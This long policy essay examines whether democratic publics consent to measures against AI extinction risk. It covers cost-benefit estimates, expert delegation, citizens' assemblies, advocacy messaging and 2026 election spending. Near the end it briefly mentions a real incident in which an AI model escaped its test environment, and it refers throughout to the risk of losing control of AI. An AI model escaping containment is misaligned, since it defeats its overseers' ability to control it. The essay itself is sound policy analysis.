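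Defenders of the ranking can reply that voters put up with bridge inspections because they cost each person little. A programme that took money from hospitals, or banned something people use, would need clearer permission. That seems right, but it only limits how much a government can ask of people. Governments could still take many cheap measures, such as the asteroid search, that few voters demand or would oppose.

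### Preferences measured in dollars

Economists often measure what people want from safety policy by how much they would pay for it. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. This sum is called the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use it to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

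The method can be applied to extinction. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 330,000 of the 330 million Americans now alive. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $3.3 trillion, without counting foreigners or future generations.

Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people and in which each American has a five in nine chance of dying. They also discount the benefit as if it all came ten years after the spending. The table compares the simple sum with their cautious figure and one based on assumptions they find more reasonable.

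| Calculation | Cut in risk | Value per life | Yearly discount | Worth to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum, everyone dies | 0.1 points | $10 million | None | $3.3 trillion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, less cautious | 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion |

The proposed measures are expected to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, or about $1,200 per American. Even on the cautious figures, their benefits would exceed that cost. Americans already alive would get about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, which is more than the expected cost even if nobody else's benefit is counted.

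The weakest part of Shulman and Thornley's argument is their estimate that the measures would cut the risk of a catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but they don't show that the measures would clear it. On their cautious figures, the plan breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points. A cut of 0.01 points would be worth only about $65 billion.

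The answer also depends on how large the risk is. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley get a risk of at least 1.85% per decade, so the measures would have to remove about a twentieth of it to achieve a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. If the true risk were closer to the 1 in 15 million that college graduates gave for extinction when they answered in odds, a reduction that large would be impossible because the entire risk would be far smaller than 0.1 points.

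Another difficulty is the price of a life, which Posner put at $50,000 in his extinction calculations. Even Shulman and Thornley's lowest figure is 140 times that. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, calls Posner's analysis fragile and questions why he based his price on what people pay to avoid unlikely deaths. The official figures also come largely from small risks, such as those in dangerous jobs. We can only guess whether people would value protection from the death of nearly everyone at the same rate.

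*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) raises the opposite objection, that cost-benefit analysis fails when the harm is total and permanent. The paper treats such harm as infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. But if nearly every option, including doing nothing, carries some tiny chance of ruin, this rule forbids them all and can't help a government choose. People don't reason this way either, since Americans in one study thought the risk would have to be about 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority.

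Shulman and Thornley's calculation also makes a stronger case for spending than for restriction. More than 90% of the costs they itemise are for pandemic protection, and they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety research and governance. To justify slowing AI in the same way, a government would have to include what people lose by waiting for its benefits, such as new medicines.

### Why Shulman and Thornley stop there

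Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be an especially high priority. But they think democratic governments should not base policy on the strongest version of it, in which failing to bring future generations into existence would be an overwhelming moral loss. That version could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government that followed it might cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies whose residents live permanently cut off from the rest of the world, ready to rebuild civilisation. Voters would soon remove that government, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermists also have moral reasons to respect voters' preferences.

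They also argue that going further would gain little, partly because safety measures overlap, so each further one tends to achieve less. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, removing half a percentage point of risk. An early-warning system that halved the second chance would also remove half a point on its own, but only a quarter of a point if the laboratories were already safer.

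Convinced longtermists have little reason to accept this second argument. If the future is as valuable as they believe, removing even the last hundredth of a percentage point of risk is worth an enormous amount. The argument from consent is stronger because it doesn't depend on how much risk remains. Shulman and Thornley add that voters who suspect longtermists of wanting unlimited sacrifices may refuse to work with them, and therefore want longtermists to keep to the cost-benefit limit in private lobbying as well as in public.

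### Leaving the decision to experts

Wiener argues that societies can't learn about rare catastrophes by trial and error, which gives a different reason to act. If voters underrate extinction risk, experience won't correct them, so someone has to correct for the error in advance. Democracies already let central banks set interest rates without asking voters, partly because voters and politicians might favour short-term gains. The case for delegating looks even stronger when changing the question can lower the public's estimate of a risk by a factor of 750,000.

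But people are also sometimes too cautious. They pay several times too much to escape some small risks, and players in one version of the extinction game were more careful than they should have been. An official who cites psychology only when the public is too calm is selecting only the errors that support a preferred policy. Wiener himself warns that precautions need careful analysis because they can create catastrophic risks of their own.

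Experts also have no special authority over values. They can tell people that the absence of a catastrophe so far proves little about the risk, but they can't call it a mistake to care more about people now alive than about future generations. Even after a reminder about the long-term future, about half of the British participants in the study by Schubert and colleagues thought that losing the first 80% of humanity made a greater difference than losing the last 20%, and most of them had probably not misunderstood anything.

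In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) doubt that the experts can separate facts from values. Both worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk. They describe a small field, located mostly in those two cities and the San Francisco Bay Area, that gets much of its money from technology billionaires. They say its most influential approach combines three uncommon beliefs: that people should use technology to move beyond human biology, that the best world contains the most total wellbeing, and that the distant future can matter more than the present.

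These beliefs can affect what counts as a risk. Cremer and Kemp point out that one founding definition treats a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. This would put a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology in the same category as extinction through nuclear war, and few voters would agree with that. In a later version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

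Some evidence suggests that people in the field have unusual values. Schubert and colleagues found that people devoted to reducing existential risk were far more likely than the public to find extinction uniquely bad. But that group was small, and the field has grown and changed since 2021. Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unrepresentative view can be correct. Epidemiologists are unrepresentative too, and governments are right to ask them how a disease spreads.

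The best reply to Cremer and Kemp is to rely on experts for narrower questions. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, so officials who act against it need no unusual theory of value. They have a weaker case when they act to prevent the loss of a future that experts find desirable. The risk estimates also involve judgment, as Cremer and Kemp say of Ord's figures, because nobody can check them against past cases. A government that relies on such numbers should at least publish the reasoning behind them and get estimates from people outside the field.

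### Emergency powers

A government that wants more power can use a threat to everyone as an excuse. Cremer and Kemp use the term "stomp reflex" for governments' tendency to respond to danger with emergency measures and then keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions came to support a large surveillance system. Nuclear weapons led Americans to accept that the president alone can order a nuclear attack, and also led to a great deal of secrecy, including about close calls.

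Giving governments more emergency powers doesn't necessarily save lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which deaths were higher where governments used more emergency provisions, even allowing for the size of the disaster. The powers might not have caused the deaths, since governments may resort to them where they are already coping badly.

Cremer and Kemp's most striking example from their own field is a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which discusses a world where new technology lets small groups destroy civilisation. It describes how everyone might wear a tag with cameras and microphones so that officials could intervene in time. Some readers take this as a thought experiment, but Cremer and Kemp object that the paper appeared in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, and that an aspiring autocrat could use it.

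This is a serious objection to drastic powers but a weak one to ordinary prevention. Safer laboratories and better vaccines don't require surveillance. Preparation may even reduce the temptation to use emergency powers, since an unprepared government has fewer alternatives in a crisis. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) suggests that a group of ordinary citizens help set the limits of emergency action in advance. Officials could then act quickly within those limits, and citizens could later review whether officials had kept to them. Courts or a parliament would also need to enforce the limits, because a panicked government might ignore a citizens' report.

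### Majorities that already agree

Safety rules may already have public consent if voters support them, even without a vote. In September 2026, 86% of Americans backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports surveys of more than 40,000 Americans, most of them in closely contested states and districts, on 14 topics including AI. Nearly all the policy questions came from bills in Congress or executive branch proposals, and on every topic most of the policies had bipartisan agreement.

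If voters of both parties agree on most policies for housing, taxes and abortion as well as AI, a government can't infer from that agreement which policies to pursue first or what their details should be. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that popular demand for AI regulation has surged, but that polls show only broadly how people would judge different rules made at different levels of government.

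Many safety rules don't have to be the public's top priority. A law that makes companies pay for independent tests takes no money from hospitals, so a legislature can pass it alongside everything else. Support from a large majority that has heard about the likely delay gives such a law about as much consent as most legislation gets. This argument doesn't extend to more demanding measures. Supporting safety standards doesn't mean agreeing to $400 billion in spending, and in the same September poll fewer than a third of Americans wanted to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety.

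### What people decide after deliberation

Surveys mostly record what people think before they have studied a subject. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group can show whether opinion would have changed anyway. A citizens' assembly also selects people by lot, but it usually meets for longer and writes recommendations. If people still ranked extinction near the bottom of their priorities after either process, it would be much harder to call the ranking a mistake.

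So far, deliberative polls on AI have mostly dealt with products and everyday decisions. *Navigating the Future of AI* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024) describes one that Meta organised on how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It reports that opinions changed significantly on some proposals and that chatbot users generally moved closer to non-users. For instance, non-users had started out much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive.

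In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered 202 Americans, and a separate group of 52 people from Colorado, to discuss a Colorado law on automated decisions in areas such as health care and housing. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, according to its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The next month, 503 people in the United States and India considered AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about using agents for medical or financial tasks, but were open to it with safeguards such as having to approve each action. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Swiss assembly of 40 people that produced 20 proposals.

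No deliberative poll seems to have measured views on extinction from AI before and after discussion. The survey by Kestin and Soares comes closest, but nearly all its respondents were already convinced that the risk should be a global priority.

A South Korean case better shows how deliberation can affect opinion on a feared technology. In 2017 the government paused construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and let a panel of 471 citizens recommend whether to finish them. The panel studied the question for about a month and then met for three days.

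| View of the two reactors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finish them | 37% | 57% |
| Abandon them | 28% | 39% |
| Undecided | 36% | 3% |

The government finished the reactors. But 53% of the panel also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future, so the panel hadn't simply become more relaxed about it. Cremer and Kemp say that people often become more concerned and readier to act once they engage with a subject, and cite citizens' assemblies on climate change. The Korean panel is a reason not to assume this. Anyone who wants the public to decide on AI after deliberation has to accept that the public might choose faster development.

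One objection to such panels is that whoever writes the briefing papers can influence the result. In the 2025 forum on AI agents, the companies taking part included Meta and Microsoft, which sell AI products, though outside academics and non-profits checked the materials. The organisers also chose the questions, so participants could discuss how agents should behave but had less chance to ask whether anyone should build them.

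Another objection is that millions of voters won't have deliberated and may reject what a few hundred people decide in their name. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues ask whether automated discussions could include many more people. They followed participants in one large deliberation for a year, up to the US midterm elections, to see whether it influenced their votes. Until automated discussion, or something like it, works at scale, a panel can advise a parliament but can't replace it. In France, for example, parliament weakened or dropped many of the citizens' climate convention's proposals, even though President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered.

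Xiyue thinks panels suit questions about values and acceptable risk, but not the diagnosis of a technical failure, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. For extinction risks, a panel could decide how much money or delay a given cut in risk is worth, while specialists estimate what each measure would achieve. Dividing the work this way would answer much of Cremer and Kemp's criticism, provided the specialists admit how uncertain their estimates are.

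### People who cannot vote

Future generations can't vote in today's elections, yet extinction would prevent them from existing. If the world's population stayed at 8 billion and people lived 80 years each, about 100 billion more people would be born over the next thousand years. A policy that counted their interests equally would make everyone now alive a small minority, which is why Shulman and Thornley expect voters to reject such a policy.

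A representative could speak for future people without having votes in proportion to their number. Wales has a commissioner who advises public bodies on how their decisions affect later generations but can't block those decisions. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 with the right to examine bills, and left the post empty when his term ended in 2006. The present generation can easily abolish such offices because future people can't object.

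Extinction also raises a problem that debt and nuclear waste don't, because it would leave no future people to be wronged. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of those people would be a loss. A commissioner who spoke for people who might never exist would be taking a side in that dispute.

Shulman and Thornley prefer to rely on the generosity of living citizens. Governments would pay for projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, but only as much as citizens are willing to give. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley hope longtermists can persuade people to give more. This arrangement still gives future people no rights of their own, but it does require their advocates to win the agreement of those who pay.

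### Consent to building the technology

Companies that build advanced AI need public consent, as do governments that would restrict it. No electorate has voted to accept a chance of extinction in return for better software. Landemore and Tang (2026) point out in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the companies define the risk thresholds by which evaluators judge them. Even if low public concern is a reason not to regulate AI, it doesn't give companies permission to build it.

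Free societies allow new products unless a law forbids them. That rule is reasonable for products that mainly affect their buyers, but it works badly when the possible victims include people who never use the product, most of whom live under other governments. Companies can answer that elected governments could have forbidden their product, but even if every American voted to accept the risk, the rest of the world would have had no say.

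Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace of AI development. They think each company and country would prefer a shared slowdown to a race if it could trust the others, and that all sides could believe what an assembly reported. An international campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, also wants citizens' deliberation to be part of global AI governance. But neither China nor the United States would have to obey such an assembly, and a government that distrusts its rival's inspectors might distrust a panel of citizens too. The assembly could still show what people in many countries would accept, which no national vote can do.

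Until such a body exists, governments have to choose without worldwide consent. Their best argument for restriction is that later voters can repeal it, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. This favours a limit with an expiry date over a permanent ban or a new surveillance system that might be hard to remove. But delay can also do permanent harm, because some people may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

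## What the evidence implies for advocacy on AI

Few American voters rank AI among their main concerns, but large majorities support safety rules for it. Advocates of such rules can try to make AI a bigger issue for voters or try to pass laws with existing support. These aims call for different messages and audiences, and a campaign can achieve one without the other.

### Leading with extinction or with present harms

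In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), by a technology founder, reports that environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the most effective harm. If so, the 14 shows that extinction did worst but doesn't show that it moved almost nobody. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

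Extinction also came last in the American message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, where jobs came first. That test had no messages about the environment, so the results don't conflict, but they show that messages about some "present harms" work much better than others.

The founder also compares two campaigns. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a London protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk. It was the group's largest protest ever. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. But signing a petition takes less effort than going to a march, and the Pennsylvania campaign had a demand that local officials could meet, since a town can block a building but not the development of AI.

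Evidence that extinction warnings have backfired is weak. The founder cites a Seismic Foundation survey as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the foundation's 2025 research among polls in which such concern held steady at about 60%. The figures probably come from different questions. Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches, which measure curiosity rather than support for a law. Few people searched for "AI extinction" even after prominent warnings, and searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after news reports about Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot.

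Warnings about extinction have worked better with politicians. ControlAI, a British campaign with three full-time staff, used them to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly.

Campaigners can also use both messages. After its focus groups, Engagious recommended starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moving on to a real incident and then catastrophe, and ending with specific laws. It didn't test the same material in another order, so the order may not matter. Since participants supported the laws whether or not they feared a catastrophe, a campaign for testing and incident reports may not need to win the argument about extinction, though a campaign to ban the most advanced AI probably does.

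### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The best-known recent campaign asked for such a ban. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, released a statement calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures.

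*Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) describes an open letter on AI safety signed by people ranging from AI scientists to celebrities and faith leaders. The signatories included Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign such a letter and put their number at over 50,000. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015.

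*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports the results of a poll that the institute released with the statement. In it, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the 5% figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But people can reject the status quo without opposing a race, and some may have had no opinion. The accurate figure of 64% was already a strong result.

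The statement did not noticeably increase public fear of extinction, which hardly changed in YouGov's polls between June 2025 and spring 2026. No government adopted the prohibition. Most of the signatures may have come from people who already agreed, but the mix of names could still have shown politicians that the cause had support in both parties.

By March 2026 the Future of Life Institute was campaigning on a wider set of harms. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration warned about AI replacing people and concentrating power. The institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters backed human oversight of AI. The pollsters had people choose between opposing statements, so the result depends on how attractive they made the alternative.

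### Persuading the public or persuading officials

The advocate Noah Wilson wants a mass movement, arguing that public concern drives government action rather than the reverse. The history of other extinction risks only partly supports him. The nuclear freeze campaign had a large majority behind it but never got a freeze, while NASA's asteroid search got funding without much public pressure.

A commenter on *Efficacy of AI activism* argues for the opposite approach, in which officials themselves come to see AI as dangerous. The commenter's example is CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments restricted once scientists clearly agreed on the danger. If officials only want to calm voters, rather than reduce a risk they understand, they may pass a rule that doesn't help.

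One weakness of working with officials is that companies are better at it. The founder reports that AI companies and their allies held more than 530 meetings with British ministers, outnumbering all other groups by 8.7 to 1. He argues that the side with more money wins mainly while an issue is obscure, and that public attention makes money less useful. But neither approach had produced a law in Britain when he wrote. The government's AI bill had stalled, despite ControlAI's parliamentarians and a poll in which 89% of respondents wanted an independent regulator.

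Appealing to the public and working with specialists can support each other if the public makes an issue hard to ignore and the specialists draft the law. *Go mobilize* (2023), a study of protests against genetically modified crops, found that AI protesters lacked political allies. That was much less true by the autumn of 2026, when members of Congress were proposing to ban superintelligence.

### Preparing for a crisis or waiting for one

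Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the poll in *The Argument* with Jain, said he worried that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue. Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022.

If a scandal or disaster does shift public opinion on AI, campaigners still need a proposal ready beforehand. In California, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of Facebook data created demand for a privacy law, and campaigners had a strict measure ready for the ballot. The measure gave legislators a deadline, and they passed their own law within a week to keep it off the ballot.

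Relying on a crisis is also riskier for AI than for privacy. The strategy can work only after people have been harmed, and if the first serious loss of control is irreversible, the public's reaction will come too late.

Some legislators have acted without a crisis. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required safety testing before release, but a year later the state passed a weaker law that requires incident reporting and makes the leading developers publish their safety plans. New York followed in December 2025, and in July 2026 Illinois added yearly outside audits. Preparation has so far won modest rules. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out that none of these laws requires an independent evaluation before a company releases a model.

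The warnings of September 2026 tested what a sudden rise in attention could add. On 15 September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. Eight days later, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). It had not become law by early December. Companies signed an accord with Trump in late September, but *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes its commitments as voluntary.

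### AI in the 2026 midterms

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. It was the first general election in which groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) puts their spending at $72.3 million, of which the industry's side spent $27.9 million and groups wanting stricter rules spent $44.4 million. The industry's smaller share was a surprise because its main network, Leading the Future, had started with more than $100 million. By October the network had reported a quarter with no new donations (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

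| Group | Main funders | Aim | General election results, as listed by Gage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president | One federal law that overrides state rules | Lost three competitive races; won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for the leading developers | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
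| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make accepting AI industry money a political liability | All 11 targets lost |

These results look better for the safety groups than they are. The 11 targets were only ten people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First provides a fairer test because it backed candidates from both parties, and party predicted the results much better than Public First's support did. The only Republican it backed who won, Senator Pete Ricketts, also had help from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). In Florida's 25th district, Public First and the industry group Leading the Future backed opposing candidates,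 and Leading the Future's candidate, a Democrat, won.

White also explains why a group's overall win rate means little. The main cryptocurrency network advertised a success rate of about 92%, but it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Even the number of competitive races is disputed. Gage counts three for Leading the Future, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only the South Carolina Senate race.

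Hashim concludes that AI didn't decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. The polls support this. Shortly before the election, fewer than 0.5% of voters told *The New York Times* and Siena that AI or data centres mattered most to their vote, compared with 22% for the economy (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. Yet in an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. All three results can be true, because a voter can call many things a major factor but can name only one as the most important.

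Most political attention went to data centres, not extinction. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI could cause human extinction, but it seems to have been unusual.

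Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that an issue most voters rank low can still matter if a small number care intensely about it. Gun control and abortion have seldom been top issues for most people either, but each has single-issue voters. It is not yet clear that AI has enough of them to swing a national race.

The election still made a strong AI law more likely, mainly because Democrats won. Hashim expects that early in 2027 Congress will require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. On the morning after the vote, he thought Democrats might end up with as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. Getting a bill past a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so even then they would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. The law will therefore need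 Trump's signature unless many Republicans defy him.

### Marches, hunger strikes and disruption

Some campaigners aim their protests at AI companies. Stop the AI Race marched on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, called the march "the biggest AI safety protest in US history", according to Futurism. One of the marchers, Guido Reichstadter, had earlier held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic, but the company kept developing new models. The strike may have influenced employees or people who read about it, but nobody seems to have measured that.

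There appear to be no published experiments on AI protests, so the closest evidence comes from climate activism. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years. It showed a random sample of 100, weighted towards those with more readers, to 2,573 adults, while another 649 saw none. In the preliminary results, reading about a protest made people treat the environment as a more important issue. Real coverage is a better guide than an invented story because newspapers often criticise the protesters.

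Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests did more than moderate ones to raise people's concern about climate change and their intention to act. The extreme protests lowered people's opinion of the activists but not their support for the cause. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies of other movements had found that extreme protest reduced support for the cause as well.

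The climate results may not carry over to AI. Nearly everyone has heard of climate change, so protesters only have to remind people of it. Those protesting about losing control of AI also have to explain the danger, which is hard to do during a road blockade. If people come to dislike the activists, they may also dismiss the unfamiliar claim.

In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab recommends copying the variety of the climate movement, in which some groups try to change how the public thinks and others press for specific policies. That would let campaigners find out what works. The lab has some stake in the answer, since its report *How to mobilize people on AI risk* lists the Climate Emergency Fund, which supports climate protesters, among the lab's donors.

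### Failed predictions and fatalism

Even a sound warning will usually look wrong afterwards. If campaigners correctly say there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, nine times out of ten no catastrophe will happen, and opponents will call the warning a false alarm. Campaigners who drop the percentage and say that disaster is coming risk even more of their credibility. Stating the odds offers only partial protection, because the public seldom keeps track of them.

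Predicting smaller events helps more, because people can check those predictions while there is still time to act. A campaigner who had predicted that models would soon break out of test environments would probably have gained credibility in 2026, judging by how the Engagious groups reacted to a real escape.

Extinction warnings could also make people fatalistic. Evidence from climate change suggests that telling people their actions matter may not be the best way to counter this. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 short interventions on 7,624 people. Some stressed that action works, some asked people to imagine the future, and others made the issue relevant to them or to people around them. Those that stressed social relevance increased sharing of news articles the most. This result may not carry over to AI advocacy,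 because sharing an article is a very small step and people already know that climate change has remedies. An AI campaign should probably at least name a specific law that officials could pass.

### Keeping both parties

Campaigners want support from both parties partly because a law that only one party supports may not survive the next election. The public was not badly split in early 2026. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and wrote that AI had not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. That April, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026) found that Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats, but that more Republicans wanted regulation than didn't, even if it meant losing the lead to China.

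The gap between the parties had widened by the autumn, and the midterms could widen it further. Most of the Republicans Public First supported are not in the new Congress, and Democrats can now present AI safety as their own issue. But losing could also push Republicans to change. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026), who was Trump's first press secretary, urges his party to put Trump's accord into law before the next presidential election.

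Specific proposals may win more support than slogans. Conservatives in the Engagious groups distrusted the idea of "more regulation" but were more receptive to particular measures, such as government tests of AI systems. Many of the men who worried that China would ignore the rules favoured a binding international agreement.

### Whether extinction campaigns help AI companies

Some critics think extinction campaigns advertise AI companies' products, since a machine that could end humanity must be very powerful. A commenter on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thinks the arguments for extinction risk are wrong, and would not join a movement focused only on them because it would help companies with their "marketing hype". The commenter would join a movement about harms that are already visible, so a campaign that mentions only extinction loses some potential allies.

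Others object to the companies' influence over the rules. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, who called the 2023 statement on extinction "openly regulatory interference". In October 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that Anthropic was warning of existential risks while planning the largest stock market launch in history.

The election spending counts against the simplest version of this criticism. If talk of extinction reliably helped AI companies, investors and OpenAI's president would have had little reason to put tens of millions of dollars into a network that opposes strict rules. But Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, and large companies can afford tests and audits that might ruin a small competitor. Campaigners who take such money should expect people to ask whose interests a rule serves. A ban on superintelligence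 is harder to explain as a favour to the industry, because the leading companies are racing to build it.

A company's motives also don't show whether its warning is true. Critics who think the danger is exaggerated have a stronger case when campaigners sound certain, because estimates of extinction risk are so uncertain. Campaigners can reply that even a small chance of extinction would justify testing and other cheap precautions, but that doesn't justify telling people that extinction is nearly certain.

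### Honesty about the reason for a campaign

If jobs, children and electricity bills move people more than extinction does, a campaigner who mainly fears extinction may be tempted not to mention it. The founder defends starting with present harms, arguing that a parent who first worries about chatbots may come to understand the wider problem. He also hopes laws passed for one reason will later serve another. Britain's Online Safety Act grew out of public anger about a teenager's suicide and now covers much more, including AI chatbots. He admits that nobody has shown this will work for the most advanced AI.

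Advocates can honestly campaign on a harm that isn't their main concern. For example, someone who believes that AI threatens both jobs and human survival can talk about jobs to people who care about jobs. This becomes misleading if the advocate doubts the harm, exaggerates it, or hides their main reason for campaigning when asked. A fair test is whether supporters would feel tricked if they learned that reason.

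Many opponents of data centres object to noise, water use and higher bills, and a company can often meet those objections by paying for its own power or building elsewhere. Neither would satisfy someone who wants to slow AI. The two groups can both support temporary bans for a while, and Goldman Sachs warned after the midterms that such bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in US data-centre capacity. But once a company offers local residents a deal that meets their demands, campaigners who want to slow AI have to oppose those residents or give up.

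Campaigners who hide their fear of catastrophe also give opponents an easy attack, because one leaked email could make an honest concern about jobs look like a pretext. Engagious's script avoids much of this problem by moving from present harms to catastrophe in the same message, so listeners hear what the campaigner fears before they decide whether to support the law.
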